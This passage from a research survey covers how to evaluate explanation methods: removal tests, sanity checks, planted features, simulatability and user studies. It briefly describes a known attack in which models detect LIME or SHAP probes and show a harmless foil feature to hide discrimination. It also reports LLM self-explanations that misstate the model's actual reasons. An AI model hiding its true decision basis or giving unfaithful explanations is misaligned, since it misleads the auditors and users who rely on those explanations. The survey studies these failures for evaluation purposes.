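A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better saliency method. The new networks are trained on altered images, so altered test images resemble their training data. On the dataset with 16 features, ROAR identified the worst ranking, because accuracy fell only once the useless features were gone and useful ones were being removed.

Hooker and colleagues then tested 18 variants of saliency methods on three collections of photographs, removing between 10% and 90% of the pixels and training five networks for each setting. The basic methods were plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network. Accuracy fell less after removing the pixels these methods ranked highest than after removing random pixels. The methods also did no better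 than an edge filter, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using the network.

SmoothGrad, which averages the maps for several noisy copies of the image, did not help. Two related methods were far better than random on all three collections: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance. Hooker and colleagues could not explain why, but noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels.

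ROAR never measures the network that produced the maps, a limitation Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network as well. If accuracy doesn't fall, the pixels may have been useless, or other pixels may contain the same information.

That second possibility is serious in the X-ray example. Suppose that a classifier relies on the tag and a saliency map correctly marks it. ROAR removes the tag from all films and trains a new classifier. Zech and colleagues found that a network can recognize the hospital almost perfectly, and it may well do so from other traces in the film. The new classifier would be about as accurate as the old one, so the correct map would get a bad score. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes more generally that ROAR indicates how well a method finds the dataset's key features, more than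 how a particular model behaves.

In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, new version presented in 2026), Song, Cha and Seo prove that an explanation containing no information about the model can get a better ROAR score than a faithful one. In their example, two features, x₁ and x₂, are each 0 or 1 at random, and the label is x₁. Some models rely on x₁ and others on x₂, and a faithful explanation marks whichever feature the model relies on. When a model relies on x₂, ROAR removes x₂, the retrained model predicts the label from x₁, and accuracy stays perfect. An explanation that always marks x₁ therefore gets a better ROAR score overall than the faithful one.

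They then looked for this effect in real networks. Blurring a saliency map can't add information about the network, because the blur uses only the map. Yet a standard blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three image datasets, nine kinds of map and three removal rates. Another simple filter, which spreads each high score to the neighboring pixels, improved it in 74. The two filters also improved scores in 78 and 76 comparisons, respectively, under ROAD, a later variant of ROAR designed to reduce such distortions. In linear fits across the unfiltered methods, the blurriness of the maps accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy.

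The likely reason is that neighboring pixels resemble each other. A network can infer scattered missing pixels from those around them, but it can't reconstruct a whole missing region. On a set of bird photographs, accuracy was 71% after removing a random half of the pixels and 28% after removing one random rectangle of the same area, although neither choice of pixels depended on the model. An earlier paper, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), found that smoothing its own maps brought their ROAR result level with those of the leading methods.

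This bias may also explain part of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which remove whole objects. Song and colleagues don't advise against ROAR, but they recommend reporting the blurriness of the maps next to the scores. The shape of the removed area can also distort the scores. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the new network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue. For instance, if a map traces a bird's outline exactly, the gray silhouette may be enough to identify the species, so accuracy stays high even though the map is good.

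### Randomizing the model

Another test changes the model rather than the input and checks whether the explanation changes too. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output to the input, until nothing it had learned remained. After each step, they computed a new saliency map for the same image and measured its similarity to the original map. A map that hardly changes can't depend much on what the network learned, so it is useless for finding faults in the network.

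Plain gradients changed when the network was randomized, and so did Grad-CAM, a method that produces a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, barely changed even when the whole network was random. The maps from both guided methods looked very similar to the output of an edge detector. In a photograph of a bird, they outline the bird. The outline comes from the photograph and the structure of the network and would be there without any training, but a person who saw it might conclude that the network had looked at the bird.

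Integrated Gradients had a mixed result. The bird was still recognizable after several blocks of layers had been randomized, and the maps also stayed similar by measures that ignored the sign of the scores. But when signs were included, the rank correlation between the old and new scores fell to about zero almost at once, because the signs had been scrambled. This happens because Integrated Gradients multiplies the average slope by the difference between the input and the baseline. If the baseline is black, every black pixel gets zero whatever the slope is, so a white digit on a black background stays visible in the map even if the slopes are random.

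In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels instead of altering the weights. They trained networks to memorize the shuffled labels with more than 95% training accuracy, then compared their maps with those of networks trained on the true labels. The gradient maps again changed substantially. The guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still highlighted most of each digit, so someone who saw only these maps could have mistaken them for sensible explanations.

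*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes the earlier conclusion about guided backpropagation and argues that the outcome of the weight test depends on the data. An ordinary photograph usually has one main object, so a trained network and a random one may both produce maps of that object, though for different reasons. The paper therefore uses images of two objects, such as a digit and a shape, with one network trained to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined each network's answer, and these maps were visibly different from those of a random network. This version of the test gives no reason to prefer plain gradients to guided backpropagation.

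*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) supports part of the original result, since all the methods it tested that leave gradients unmodified were sensitive to randomization. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticizes the layer-by-layer procedure. Seth and Sankarapu note that the results depend on how researchers scale the maps, the order in which they randomize the layers, and how they measure similarity.

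Passing any version of the test proves little. A program that turned the network's weights into a meaningless pattern of colored dots would pass, since new weights would produce new dots. Adebayo and colleagues accordingly presented the test as a way to rule methods out. Some authors still conclude more from it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces an image classifier with built-in saliency maps and finds that the maps change when the classifier's layers are randomized. It infers that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", but the result supports only the weaker claim that the maps depend on the weights.

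### Planting a known answer

All of these tests are indirect because nobody knows which features the model uses. Researchers can get around this by building a case in which they do know, most simply with synthetic data. Moustafa's *A Novel Approach for Benchmarking Local Binary Classification XAI Methods*, a project presented in 2025, generates tables with 10,000 rows and 48 features. Twelve known rules produce the labels. One rule, for example, adds up the squares of several features and applies a threshold, while another places the two classes in separate clusters. For every row, the dataset records which features decided the label. The benchmark scores an explanation by how many of these features it finds, how many wrong ones it adds, and whether it ranks them correctly.

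Such a record shows how the label was generated, which isn't necessarily how the model predicts it. Moustafa trained a standard model on each of 4,082 generated datasets and selected 11 that ranged from the worst predictions to the best. Where the predictions were poor, the model had presumably not learned the rule. A faithful explanation would include the irrelevant features the model used, and the benchmark would count this as an error. The scores are most meaningful for datasets on which the model is nearly perfect, and even then only if no other combination of features would predict the labels equally well.

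The two-object images in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* are better designed in this respect. If the digit and the shape vary independently, a network can't learn to name the digit by looking at the shape. High accuracy on new images is then good evidence that the network uses the digit, but it may use only part of it. For example, it may recognize a 7 from its top stroke, so a map that marks only that stroke could be right.

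Researchers can also plant the answer in the model, as Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) did for tabular data in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*. A Rashomon set is a group of models that make similar predictions but may arrive at them in different ways. Accuracy can't show which of these models is fair, so people use explanations to find out, and need to know whether the explanations are right.

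Rawal and colleagues used ten models from a known attack on LIME and SHAP. For real people in the data, each model bases its decision on a single protected feature, race or gender. For the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP generates, it switches to a harmless feature, the foil. The explanation then attributes the decision to the foil, which hides the discrimination. These models resemble the wrapper of Hsia and colleagues, which also detects unusual inputs and behaves differently on them.

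Rawal and colleagues tested the metrics rather than the explanation methods. They wrote correct explanations that named the protected feature and false ones that named a foil, then checked which each metric ranked higher. Two of the metrics resemble removal tests. PGI measures how much the output changes when one alters the features that the explanation calls important, and PGU does the same for the unimportant features. PGI failed to rank the correct explanation higher for 3 of the 10 models, and PGU failed for 7. In one credit-decision model, PGI was 0.032 for the correct explanation and 0.148 for the false one.

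The paper's own metric, AXE, made no errors. It never alters an input. For each person, it takes the features listed as important in the explanation, finds the people in the dataset who are most similar in those features, and uses the model's outputs for them to predict its output for that person. An explanation scores well if these predictions are usually correct. For the same credit model, the correct explanation scored 1.000 and the false one 0.680.

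AXE avoids the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but it measures whether a feature predicts the model's output, and the model may not use a feature that does. In this experiment, the predictive feature was also the one the model used, because each model used a single feature on real data. With a suppressor variable such as the interference sensor, an explanation that named only this sensor would score poorly even though the model needs it, because the sensor alone predicts the output poorly.

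The opposite error is also possible. If an X-ray classifier relies on the lungs, an explanation that named the tag would still score fairly high, because the tag and pneumonia usually occur together in the data and so the tag also predicts the classifier's output. An explanation that named the lungs should score higher, but only because of the films on which the tag and the lungs point to different diagnoses, and there may be few such films.

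The same design works for language models, where the true reasons for an output are especially hard to guess. Researchers can train a model to recommend a particular hotel whenever a user mentions a particular city, confirm that changing the city changes the recommendation, and then check whether an explanation method identifies the city as the reason. If it identifies the user's budget instead, the researchers know the explanation is wrong.

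Failing a test with a planted feature is better evidence of how a method will do on ordinary models than passing one. If a method can't find a single strong, isolated feature, there is little reason to trust it on a model that combines hundreds of weak ones. But finding the planted feature shows only that the method can find features of that kind. A planted rule is usually simple, and researchers already know its form. A model trained on ordinary data may use features that nobody has a name for, that interact, or that are so redundant that removing any one has no effect. Success is more convincing if the planted feature resembles the suspected one. A hospital worried about tags could put artificial tags on some of its training films, train a classifier that demonstrably uses them, and check whether the saliency method marks them. This would still not show that the method detects subtler signs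 of which hospital a film came from.

### When the metrics disagree

If the removal tests all measured faithfulness, they should rank explanation methods in roughly the same order. Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, checked this with a benchmark called LATEC. They applied 17 saliency methods to nine datasets of photographs, medical scans and three-dimensional shapes, with three network designs for each type of data, and scored the resulting maps with 20 metrics, 11 of them for faithfulness. Here are some of the ranks for two-dimensional images, where 1 is best and 17 is worst:

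| Method | Insertion | Deletion | ROAD | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Gradients | 1 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Integrated Gradients | 5 | 14 | 12 | 13 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | 14 | 11 | 16 | 1 |
| LRP for attention | 4 | 6 | 1 | 17 |
| Kernel SHAP | 16 | 16 | 11 | 8 |

LRP divides a network's output among its inputs by passing it back layer by layer, and LRP for attention adapts this to networks that use attention weights. LRP ranks first by one metric and next to last by another, and the rankings are nearly reversed for LRP for attention. A researcher who used only one of these metrics could have recommended either method, depending on which metric they chose.

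Some of this disagreement is to be expected because the metrics measure different things. LATEC's sufficiency metric, unlike the ERASER score of the same name, checks whether inputs with similar explanations receive the same prediction. Even a correct explanation can score well on insertion and poorly on deletion. If a photograph shows two dogs, the pixels of one may be enough to restore the label "dog", but deleting them leaves the other dog, and the model's confidence hardly falls. The choice between insertion and deletion therefore depends on whether the explanation should identify features that are enough for the prediction or features that the prediction can't do without.

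To measure the disagreement, Klein and colleagues tested whether each method's ranks varied less across metrics than random ranks would. The ranks of Kernel SHAP, Expected Gradients and one other SHAP variant did so in a large majority of cases. The ranks of four other methods, including DeepLIFT and a simple method that covers parts of the image, did so in only about 27% of cases. Consistent ranks can also be low, as Kernel SHAP's mostly were on the faithfulness metrics for images.

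The rankings also depended on the type of data. By median rank for faithfulness, LIME was 16th of 17 methods on images but 6th of 14 on three-dimensional point clouds, which have fewer dimensions. Within one type of data, the rankings usually stayed similar across datasets and network designs. Neither VarGrad nor SmoothGrad made the maps substantially more faithful by LATEC's metrics, so LATEC did not confirm the advantage that ROAR had found for VarGrad.

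Metrics that agree may share a flaw. LATEC's three complexity metrics, which measure how compact an explanation is, produced almost identical rankings. They treat each pixel separately and ignore its position, so all three rated Grad-CAM's maps, which typically highlight one connected region, as more complex than maps of scattered dots. Klein and colleagues consider these rankings counterintuitive and advise caution.

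Klein and colleagues recommend using many metrics, ranking the methods by each, and reporting both the average rank and the spread. By this standard, Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines, was consistently among the best for faithfulness and robustness. Using many metrics makes it harder to pick one that favors a particular method, and the spread shows where a ranking is uncertain. But nearly all of LATEC's faithfulness metrics alter the input and run the model again, so averaging does not remove a bias they share, such as the one caused by unfamiliar inputs. Klein and colleagues also ranked the methods only relative to each other and did not try to establish whether any is faithful in absolute terms, so the best-ranked method may still mark the wrong pixels in a given model.

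## Tests of whether an explanation helps predict the model

Researchers can also test whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's outputs. Someone who knows how a model decides should be able to anticipate its output for a new input. Researchers measure how often observers predict the outputs correctly with and without explanations. The improvement shows how much the explanations add to simulatability, which is how well an observer can predict what the model will do.

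The observer also has to predict the model's mistakes. In the X-ray example, an observer who understands that the classifier relies on the hospital tag should predict "pneumonia" for a healthy patient whose film shows the tag. Observers can be people, but many researchers use trained models, formulas or language models instead.

### People as observers

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested how well people could predict the outputs of models that classify text and tabular data. In forward simulation, participants predict the model's output for an input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predict the output for an altered version of the input. For example, they might learn that a classifier rated a film review as positive because of the word "superb", and then predict its rating after "superb" is replaced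 with "decent". Hase and Bansal measured participants' accuracy before and after giving them access to explanations.

The study had over 2,100 responses. LIME improved accuracy in both tasks on the tabular data, but many of the differences between explanation methods were not statistically significant. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, attribute the lack of significance to participants learning from only 16 or 32 examples.

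Participants also rated the explanations, but their ratings did not predict how much an explanation helped in counterfactual simulation. Explanations that combined several methods were among the highest rated but did not clearly improve accuracy on either kind of data. Asking people whether an explanation is good therefore cannot replace testing what they can do with it.

Pruthi and colleagues ran a similar study with 30 crowdworkers. Each worker studied 40 film reviews with a classifier's outputs and explanations, then guessed its outputs for 20 new reviews without explanations. The classifier labeled 93.5% of reviews correctly, so workers could have scored well by simply judging the reviews themselves. To prevent this, the researchers chose reviews so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. Average accuracy was 68% for workers who had seen LIME's highlights, 69% for highlights based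 on attention weights, and 75% for highlights of randomly chosen words. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that random highlights are better. A moderate benefit is hard to detect with so few people.

### Explanations that give away the answer

An observer who sees explanations during the test can also predict the model's outputs without understanding the model, if the explanations merely encode those outputs. Researchers call this answer leakage. One example is an explanation that encodes the output by highlighting periods and commas, which EVAL-X was meant to detect.

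Genuine explanations can leak the answer too. If a classifier's written explanation is that a clouded lung indicates pneumonia, anyone who reads it knows the diagnosis. SHAP scores leak the output by design, because they add up to the output minus a baseline. Selbæk and Hammer warn against a predictor that adds up the SHAP scores for each known input and averages these sums over similar inputs, because it would make the same predictions from invented scores with the same sums.

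Counterfactual simulation avoids the simplest form of leakage, because the observer already knows the output that the explanation could reveal and must predict the model's output for a changed input.

Another remedy is a metric called leakage-adjusted simulatability. An explanation counts as leaking if a second model can predict the output from the explanation alone. The metric averages the accuracy gain for leaking explanations and the gain for the others, giving both groups equal weight. Pruthi and colleagues doubt that this solves the problem. If 99 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 40 points, and the remaining one changes nothing, the metric still shows a gain of 20 points, and if all 100 leak, it is undefined.

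### Student models

Pruthi and colleagues instead withhold explanations during the test. They call the model they want to explain the teacher, and train a second model, the student, to imitate it. One copy of the student learns from inputs and the teacher's outputs. Another copy also receives the teacher's explanations during training. At test time both copies see only new inputs. If f_T is the teacher and f_S the student, simulation accuracy is

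A(f_S, f_T) = the share of test inputs x for which f_S(x) = f_T(x)

The value of the explanations is the accuracy of the student that had them minus the accuracy of the student that didn't.

The explanations were highlighted words, which the students used in two ways. Attention regularization adds a penalty when the student's attention weights differ from the highlights. In multitask learning, the student predicts the highlights as well as the output.

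The teacher was a classifier of film reviews built on BERT, a language model from Google. Seven attribution methods each highlighted the top 10% of words in a review, but they often highlighted different words. LIME and Integrated Gradients, for instance, shared only 16% of their words, where random choice would give 10%. The table shows some of the simulation accuracies, in percent, for a BERT student with attention regularization and for an LSTM, an older kind of network, with multitask learning. The columns give the number of training examples.

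| Highlighted words | BERT, 1,000 | BERT, 2,000 | LSTM, 4,000 | LSTM, 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 92.6 | 71.1 | 85.1 |
| Random | 90.6 | 92.4 | 75.8 | 86.4 |
| Encoding the output | 82.8 | 88.3 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
| LIME | 91.3 | 92.6 | 77.1 | 87.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 92.6 | 93.6 | 78.8 | 87.3 |
| Attention weights | 93.9 | 95.2 | 78.1 | 88.3 |

The BERT student did worse with highlights that merely encoded the output, because it could not use them at test time. Attention weights did best overall, followed by Integrated Gradients, while LIME and plain gradients were among the least effective. Attention weights also did well with multitask learning and with the LSTM in the table, which has no attention weights of its own, so their success is probably not just a result of attention regularization favoring them.

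Removal tests produce a different ranking, with LIME best on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that LIME did best because it fits its simple model to sentences with missing words, which resemble the inputs in those tests.

The LSTM's results also show why a gain over no explanations isn't enough. With 4,000 examples, random highlights raised its accuracy by 4.7 points and highlights that encoded the output by 6.3, compared with 7.0 for attention weights. The gains from these two controls were not statistically significant, but they suggest the extra task may have helped this student whatever the highlights contained. With 8,000 examples, attention weights had a clearer lead over both controls.

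### Why the target matters

A rise in the student's accuracy is evidence about the teacher's explanations only because the student's task is to match the teacher. Suppose the teacher is the X-ray classifier that relies on the hospital tag, and its saliency maps correctly mark the tag. A student trained with these maps learns to rely on the tag too. It agrees with the teacher more often but may misdiagnose more patients, so the maps could seem harmful if the student were scored against the true diagnoses.

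Predicting the teacher's output overlaps with predicting the true label. The film-review teacher was right on 93.5% of reviews, so a student that always gave the true label would agree with it that often without predicting any of its mistakes. Some of the gain from 91.5% to 93.9% in the table could therefore come from the student learning to classify reviews better. Reporting agreement with the teacher separately for the reviews the teacher got wrong would show how much.

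Pruthi and colleagues also tested explanations from people, who had labeled film reviews and highlighted the passages that justified their labels. With 600 training reviews, a BERT student reached 75.5% accuracy without these rationales and 81.5% with them, using attention regularization. With 1,200 reviews, the gain shrank from 6.0 points to 2.9. Using the rationales through multitask learning instead did not help with 600 reviews and added 1.4 points with 1,200. Accuracy fell as the researchers randomly removed more of the highlighted words (correlation −0.72).

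Here the teacher's outputs are the human labels, which are also the true labels, so the experiment has the same form as training a classifier with rationales to make it more accurate. It shows that the rationales contained information about the labels that the student could use, and it supports the student design as a way to measure this. But it is not evidence about explanations of machine-learning models, because no model produced the labels or the rationales.

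The results can also depend on the student. Selbæk and Hammer object that a trained student's gain reflects both the explanations and the student's own capacity to learn. A stronger student may learn more from the same explanation, or find patterns in the training data that the explanation never contained, and the ranking of two explanation methods could change with the student.

Pruthi and colleagues measured this dependence with a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. The correlation averaged 0.95 across different training settings for one type of student, but only 0.52 across all combinations of student and learning strategy. They recommend averaging over diverse students and checking the result with the intended users. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) compares a trained observer with people. The observer did relatively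 well with explanations that helped people, including those in Hase and Bansal's study, and worse with explanations that didn't.

### Rebuilding the model from its explanation

Selbæk and Hammer do without a student. They turn an explanation of a tabular model into a curve for each feature, which gives that feature's effect at each of its values. To predict the model's output for a new input, they read off the curves and add them up:

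g(x) = c₀ + c₁(x₁) + c₂(x₂) + … + c_d(x_d)

The constant c₀ only sets the average level, and nothing else is adjusted to fit the model, so any success comes from the curves. The score is R², which is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the model's outputs. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, always predicting the average scores 0, and anything worse than that scores below 0.

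Partial dependence plots (PDP) and accumulated local effects (ALE), which add up the effects of small changes in a feature, are already curves. SHAP gives separate scores for each input, so Selbæk and Hammer make a curve by sorting a feature's scores by the feature's value, dividing them into 20 bins and averaging each bin. They do the same for LIME after multiplying each slope by the feature's distance from its average.

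Their theorem is that with independent features, the partial dependence curves add up to the best additive summary of the model, meaning the one with the smallest mean squared error. The proof splits the model into a constant, a part for each feature, and parts that depend on combinations of features. Because the features are independent, these parts are uncorrelated, so no one-feature curve can reproduce any of the combined parts. The best additive summary therefore keeps the constant and the single-feature parts, which are the partial dependence curves.

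The model f = x₁ × x₂ shows why independence matters. Suppose both features average zero. The partial dependence curve for x₁ is flat, because for any fixed x₁ the average of x₁ × x₂ over all values of x₂ is zero. The curve for x₂ is flat too, and R² is 0. If the features are independent, no other curves could do better. But if x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, the output is x₁², which a single curve can reproduce perfectly, even though the partial dependence curves are still flat.

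In this example, SHAP scores also average out to flat curves when the features are independent. But when the features are always equal, each feature's score is half of x₁² minus a constant, and adding the two curves recovers the output exactly. This happens because averaging the scores over real inputs makes the curves reflect the dependence between the features.

Selbæk and Hammer tested the four methods on 13 real datasets with four types of model. As a control, they shuffled the values along each curve, which keeps the sizes of the effects but assigns them to the wrong feature values.

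| Method | R², intact curves | R², shuffled curves |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | −0.416 |
| ALE | 0.713 | −0.741 |
| PDP | 0.702 | −0.654 |
| LIME | 0.540 | −0.218 |

All four shuffled explanations predicted less accurately than always guessing the average, so a high score depends on the content of the curves. LIME's score fell least, but only because its curves are flatter and so produce smaller errors when they are wrong.

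SHAP beat partial dependence on 12 of the 13 real datasets. On five artificial datasets with independent features, partial dependence won every time, but by only 0.005 on average. The ranking therefore reverses when the features are independent, as expected from the theorem.

Two further results make SHAP's lead on real data look less important. When the researchers rescaled each curve to fit the model, partial dependence rose to 0.805 and SHAP to 0.823, so most of the original gap came from curves with roughly the right shape but the wrong size. They also built curves without any explanation method, by averaging the model's outputs for each value of a feature, and these scored 0.781 after the same rescaling. By this measure, SHAP's curves contain only a little more information than these simple averages.

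Selbæk and Hammer also used damaged explanations to test six metrics. They added increasing noise to the curves, shuffled them as a final step, and checked how often each metric rated the intact explanation higher, which would happen half the time by guessing.

| Metric | Correct, average of all damage levels | Correct, shuffled curves only |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 98.0% | 99.8% |
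| R² of the rebuilt model | 96.7% | 99.5% |
| Max-sensitivity | 95.8% | 95.6% |
| Infidelity | 73.8% | 34.7% |
| Sparseness | 34.6% | 29.1% |
| Complexity | 32.4% | 28.3% |

Faithfulness correlation and infidelity both compare an explanation with how the model's output changes when its inputs are altered. Infidelity handled noise correctly but usually gave better scores to the shuffled curves, apparently because it depends mainly on the size of the feature scores. Sparseness and complexity give better scores to explanations that concentrate on few features. Noise tends to inflate some feature's score by chance, which makes an explanation more concentrated and improves both metrics. Neither is meant to measure faithfulness, but when a benchmark lists them next to faithfulness scores, readers may assume that a better number means a better explanation.

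Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that the test may favor their own metric, because it damages the curves from which that metric is computed. Even so, faithfulness correlation did at least as well. Unlike a student, their method works only with explanations that can be written as functions of the features, and as they use it, it can't reward an explanation for describing how features interact. It also doesn't measure whether a person could understand the curves.

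### Language models that explain themselves

A language model can explain its answer in prose, which can't be plotted as a curve. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses other language models as observers in a counterfactual simulation. It tested the explanations of 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions.

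A model might read a description of a patient, predict whether the patient has heart disease and explain why. Five observer models that know this prediction then predict the first model's answer for a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it. Other questions concern diabetes, breast cancer, income, employees who may quit, a bank's marketing and moral dilemmas. Except for the moral dilemmas, the second question comes from the same dataset as the first and differs in at most two features, so the researchers avoid inventing patients who could not exist.

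An observer that is already right 90% of the time has less room to improve than one that is right 60% of the time. The researchers therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, explanations raised the observers' average accuracy from 72.50% to 82.05%. The normalized gain, which is the share of the observers' errors that the explanations removed, is (0.8205 − 0.7250) / (1 − 0.7250) = 0.0955 / 0.2750, or about 35%.

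All 18 models had positive gains overall, from 11% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 37% for a small Gemma 3 model. Larger models had larger gains within the Qwen 3 family, but there was no clear trend among the proprietary models. The gain also depended on the subject, averaging 43% for diabetes and 6% for the moral dilemmas. All the Gemma 3 models had negative gains on the dilemmas, meaning their explanations made observers worse at predicting them.

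Mayne and colleagues classify 5% to 15% of explanations as highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted the wrong answer after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. Its explanation was that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not intervening. When the men and women swapped places, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

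The label "highly misleading" may be too strong for some cases, because a case can meet the definition even if the observers would have been wrong without the explanation. Some errors are also unavoidable, since a language model may give different answers to the same question. The researchers estimated that an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would achieve a normalized gain of 78% for Qwen 3 32B. The measured gain was 36%, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall.

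### Whose explanation helps

A plausible explanation from any source might help an observer, for example by pointing out that age matters for heart disease. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. These are the normalized gains for the three best models in each family:

| Model family | Own explanations | Other models' explanations |
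|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations were better than those from other models in every family, and the differences were statistically significant. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. But explanations from other models, which had no access to the decision process they were explaining, produced about 90% of the gain. Another model could therefore supply most of the information that helped the observers from the question and answer alone.

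Part of the gain also came because observers without explanations too often expected the second answer to differ from the first. As an observer, Qwen 3 32B wrongly predicted a change in 39% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and explanations reduced this to 20%.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar experiment with human observers. Twenty-eight participants predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions after seeing its answer to a related question. Explanations raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, but their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some participants changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because the explanation contained a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to the model's next answer.

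Language models used as observers in the same study gained far more than people did, about 30 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. The format may explain part of the difference, since these observers also judged whether the information allowed an inference, whereas people always guessed. On the questions people answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. How much an explanation helps a language model is therefore poor evidence of how much it helps people.

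Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared different kinds of explanation for three small language models that answered questions about a text. The observer, GPT-5 mini, had to predict each model's exact answer to another question about the same text. For Llama 3 8B, a chain of thought raised the observer's accuracy by 24.0 points. Naming the sentence that an attribution method ranked most influential raised it by 16.9 points, while an explanation written after the answer raised it by only 3.2. Naming the most influential word made no real difference.

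Again, much of the benefit was not specific to the model. Llama's chains of thought raised accuracy by an average of 18.2 points when the observer used them to predict the two other models. Hong and Roth also trained students on the explanations, following Pruthi and colleagues. The results of the two designs agreed most for chains of thought, but were weakly or even negatively correlated for attributions. So an explanation that helps an observer who reads it during the test may be of little use for training.

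For the Qwen 3 models, however, Mayne and colleagues found that explanations addressed to the user helped predict the model more than chains of thought did. The chains of thought were over five times as long as those explanations, which may have made the relevant information harder to find.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a less favorable result on a different set of tasks. Explanations from two Qwen models did not help five observers, the strongest of which was Claude Opus 4.8. After further training, the models' explanations helped weak observers but hurt strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. The choice of tasks may explain the contrast with Mayne and colleagues, but then the gains for classification questions may not carry over to other uses.

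### Predictive help and faithfulness

Mayne and colleagues present their gain as a measure of faithfulness, on the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model on related inputs. Hong and Roth caution that an explanation can help with prediction without being a faithful account of how the model decided. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* likewise treats usefulness as separate from faithfulness and plausibility.

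The cautious view fits the evidence better. Explanations from other models, which can't have been reports of the model's reasoning, helped almost as much as its own explanations. The extra gain from a model's own explanations, about 2 to 4 percentage points in Mayne and colleagues' comparison, is better evidence of faithfulness than the total gain. Even this extra gain might come from explanations that reflect the model's general habits, such as giving more weight to income than to education, without describing how it reached a particular answer.

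A faithful explanation can also fail to improve an observer's predictions, since the observer may already predict the model well or may ignore the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models used as observers can bypass explanations. The result also depends on the new inputs used in the test. If every film keeps its original tag, an observer who can already predict the X-ray classifier's output from the lungs may gain little from learning that it relies on the tag.

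Failed predictions can be more informative than successful ones. If GPT-5.2 had decided by the principle of not taking active measures, it should have continued straight ahead after the men and women swapped places, but it didn't. If it gives the same two answers when asked repeatedly, the principle can't have been its whole reason.

The most useful test inputs are those for which competing explanations predict different outputs. Real data may contain few of them, but researchers can create them, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the markers on X-rays. Suppose one observer believes a classifier relies on the markers and another believes it relies on the lungs. If only the first observer correctly predicts the classifier's outputs for the altered X-rays, that is strong evidence that the outputs depend on the markers, though it does not show how the classifier computes its outputs.

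## Experiments with people: whether explanations improve decisions

Someone who can predict a model's output doesn't necessarily make better decisions with its help. A radiologist who knows that a classifier relies on a hospital tag still has to diagnose the patient. Ideally, an explanation would lead the radiologist to follow the classifier when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. To test this, researchers have people make decisions with and without explanations and compare how many they get right.

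### Separating the explanation from the prediction

A model's prediction can improve a decision even without an explanation. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) measured the effects of both in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*. Participants looked at photographs of 24 plates of food and judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. Some also received recommendations, with or without explanations, from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time.

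| What participants received | Participants | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 18 | 46% |
| Photograph and recommendation | 19 | 68% |
| Photograph, recommendation and explanation | 65 | 74% |

If the study had included only the first and last groups, the explanations would have appeared to add 28 points, but 22 of those points came from the recommendation. The right baseline is therefore a group that sees the recommendation without an explanation.

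The remaining gain of 6 points was statistically significant, and Buçinca and colleagues report the same main results when they repeated the experiment. But the baseline group had only 19 people, and the statistical test apparently treated each person's 24 answers as independent, which would make the result look more certain than it was. The participants with explanations also did no better than the AI alone would have.

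### When people and the AI are equally good

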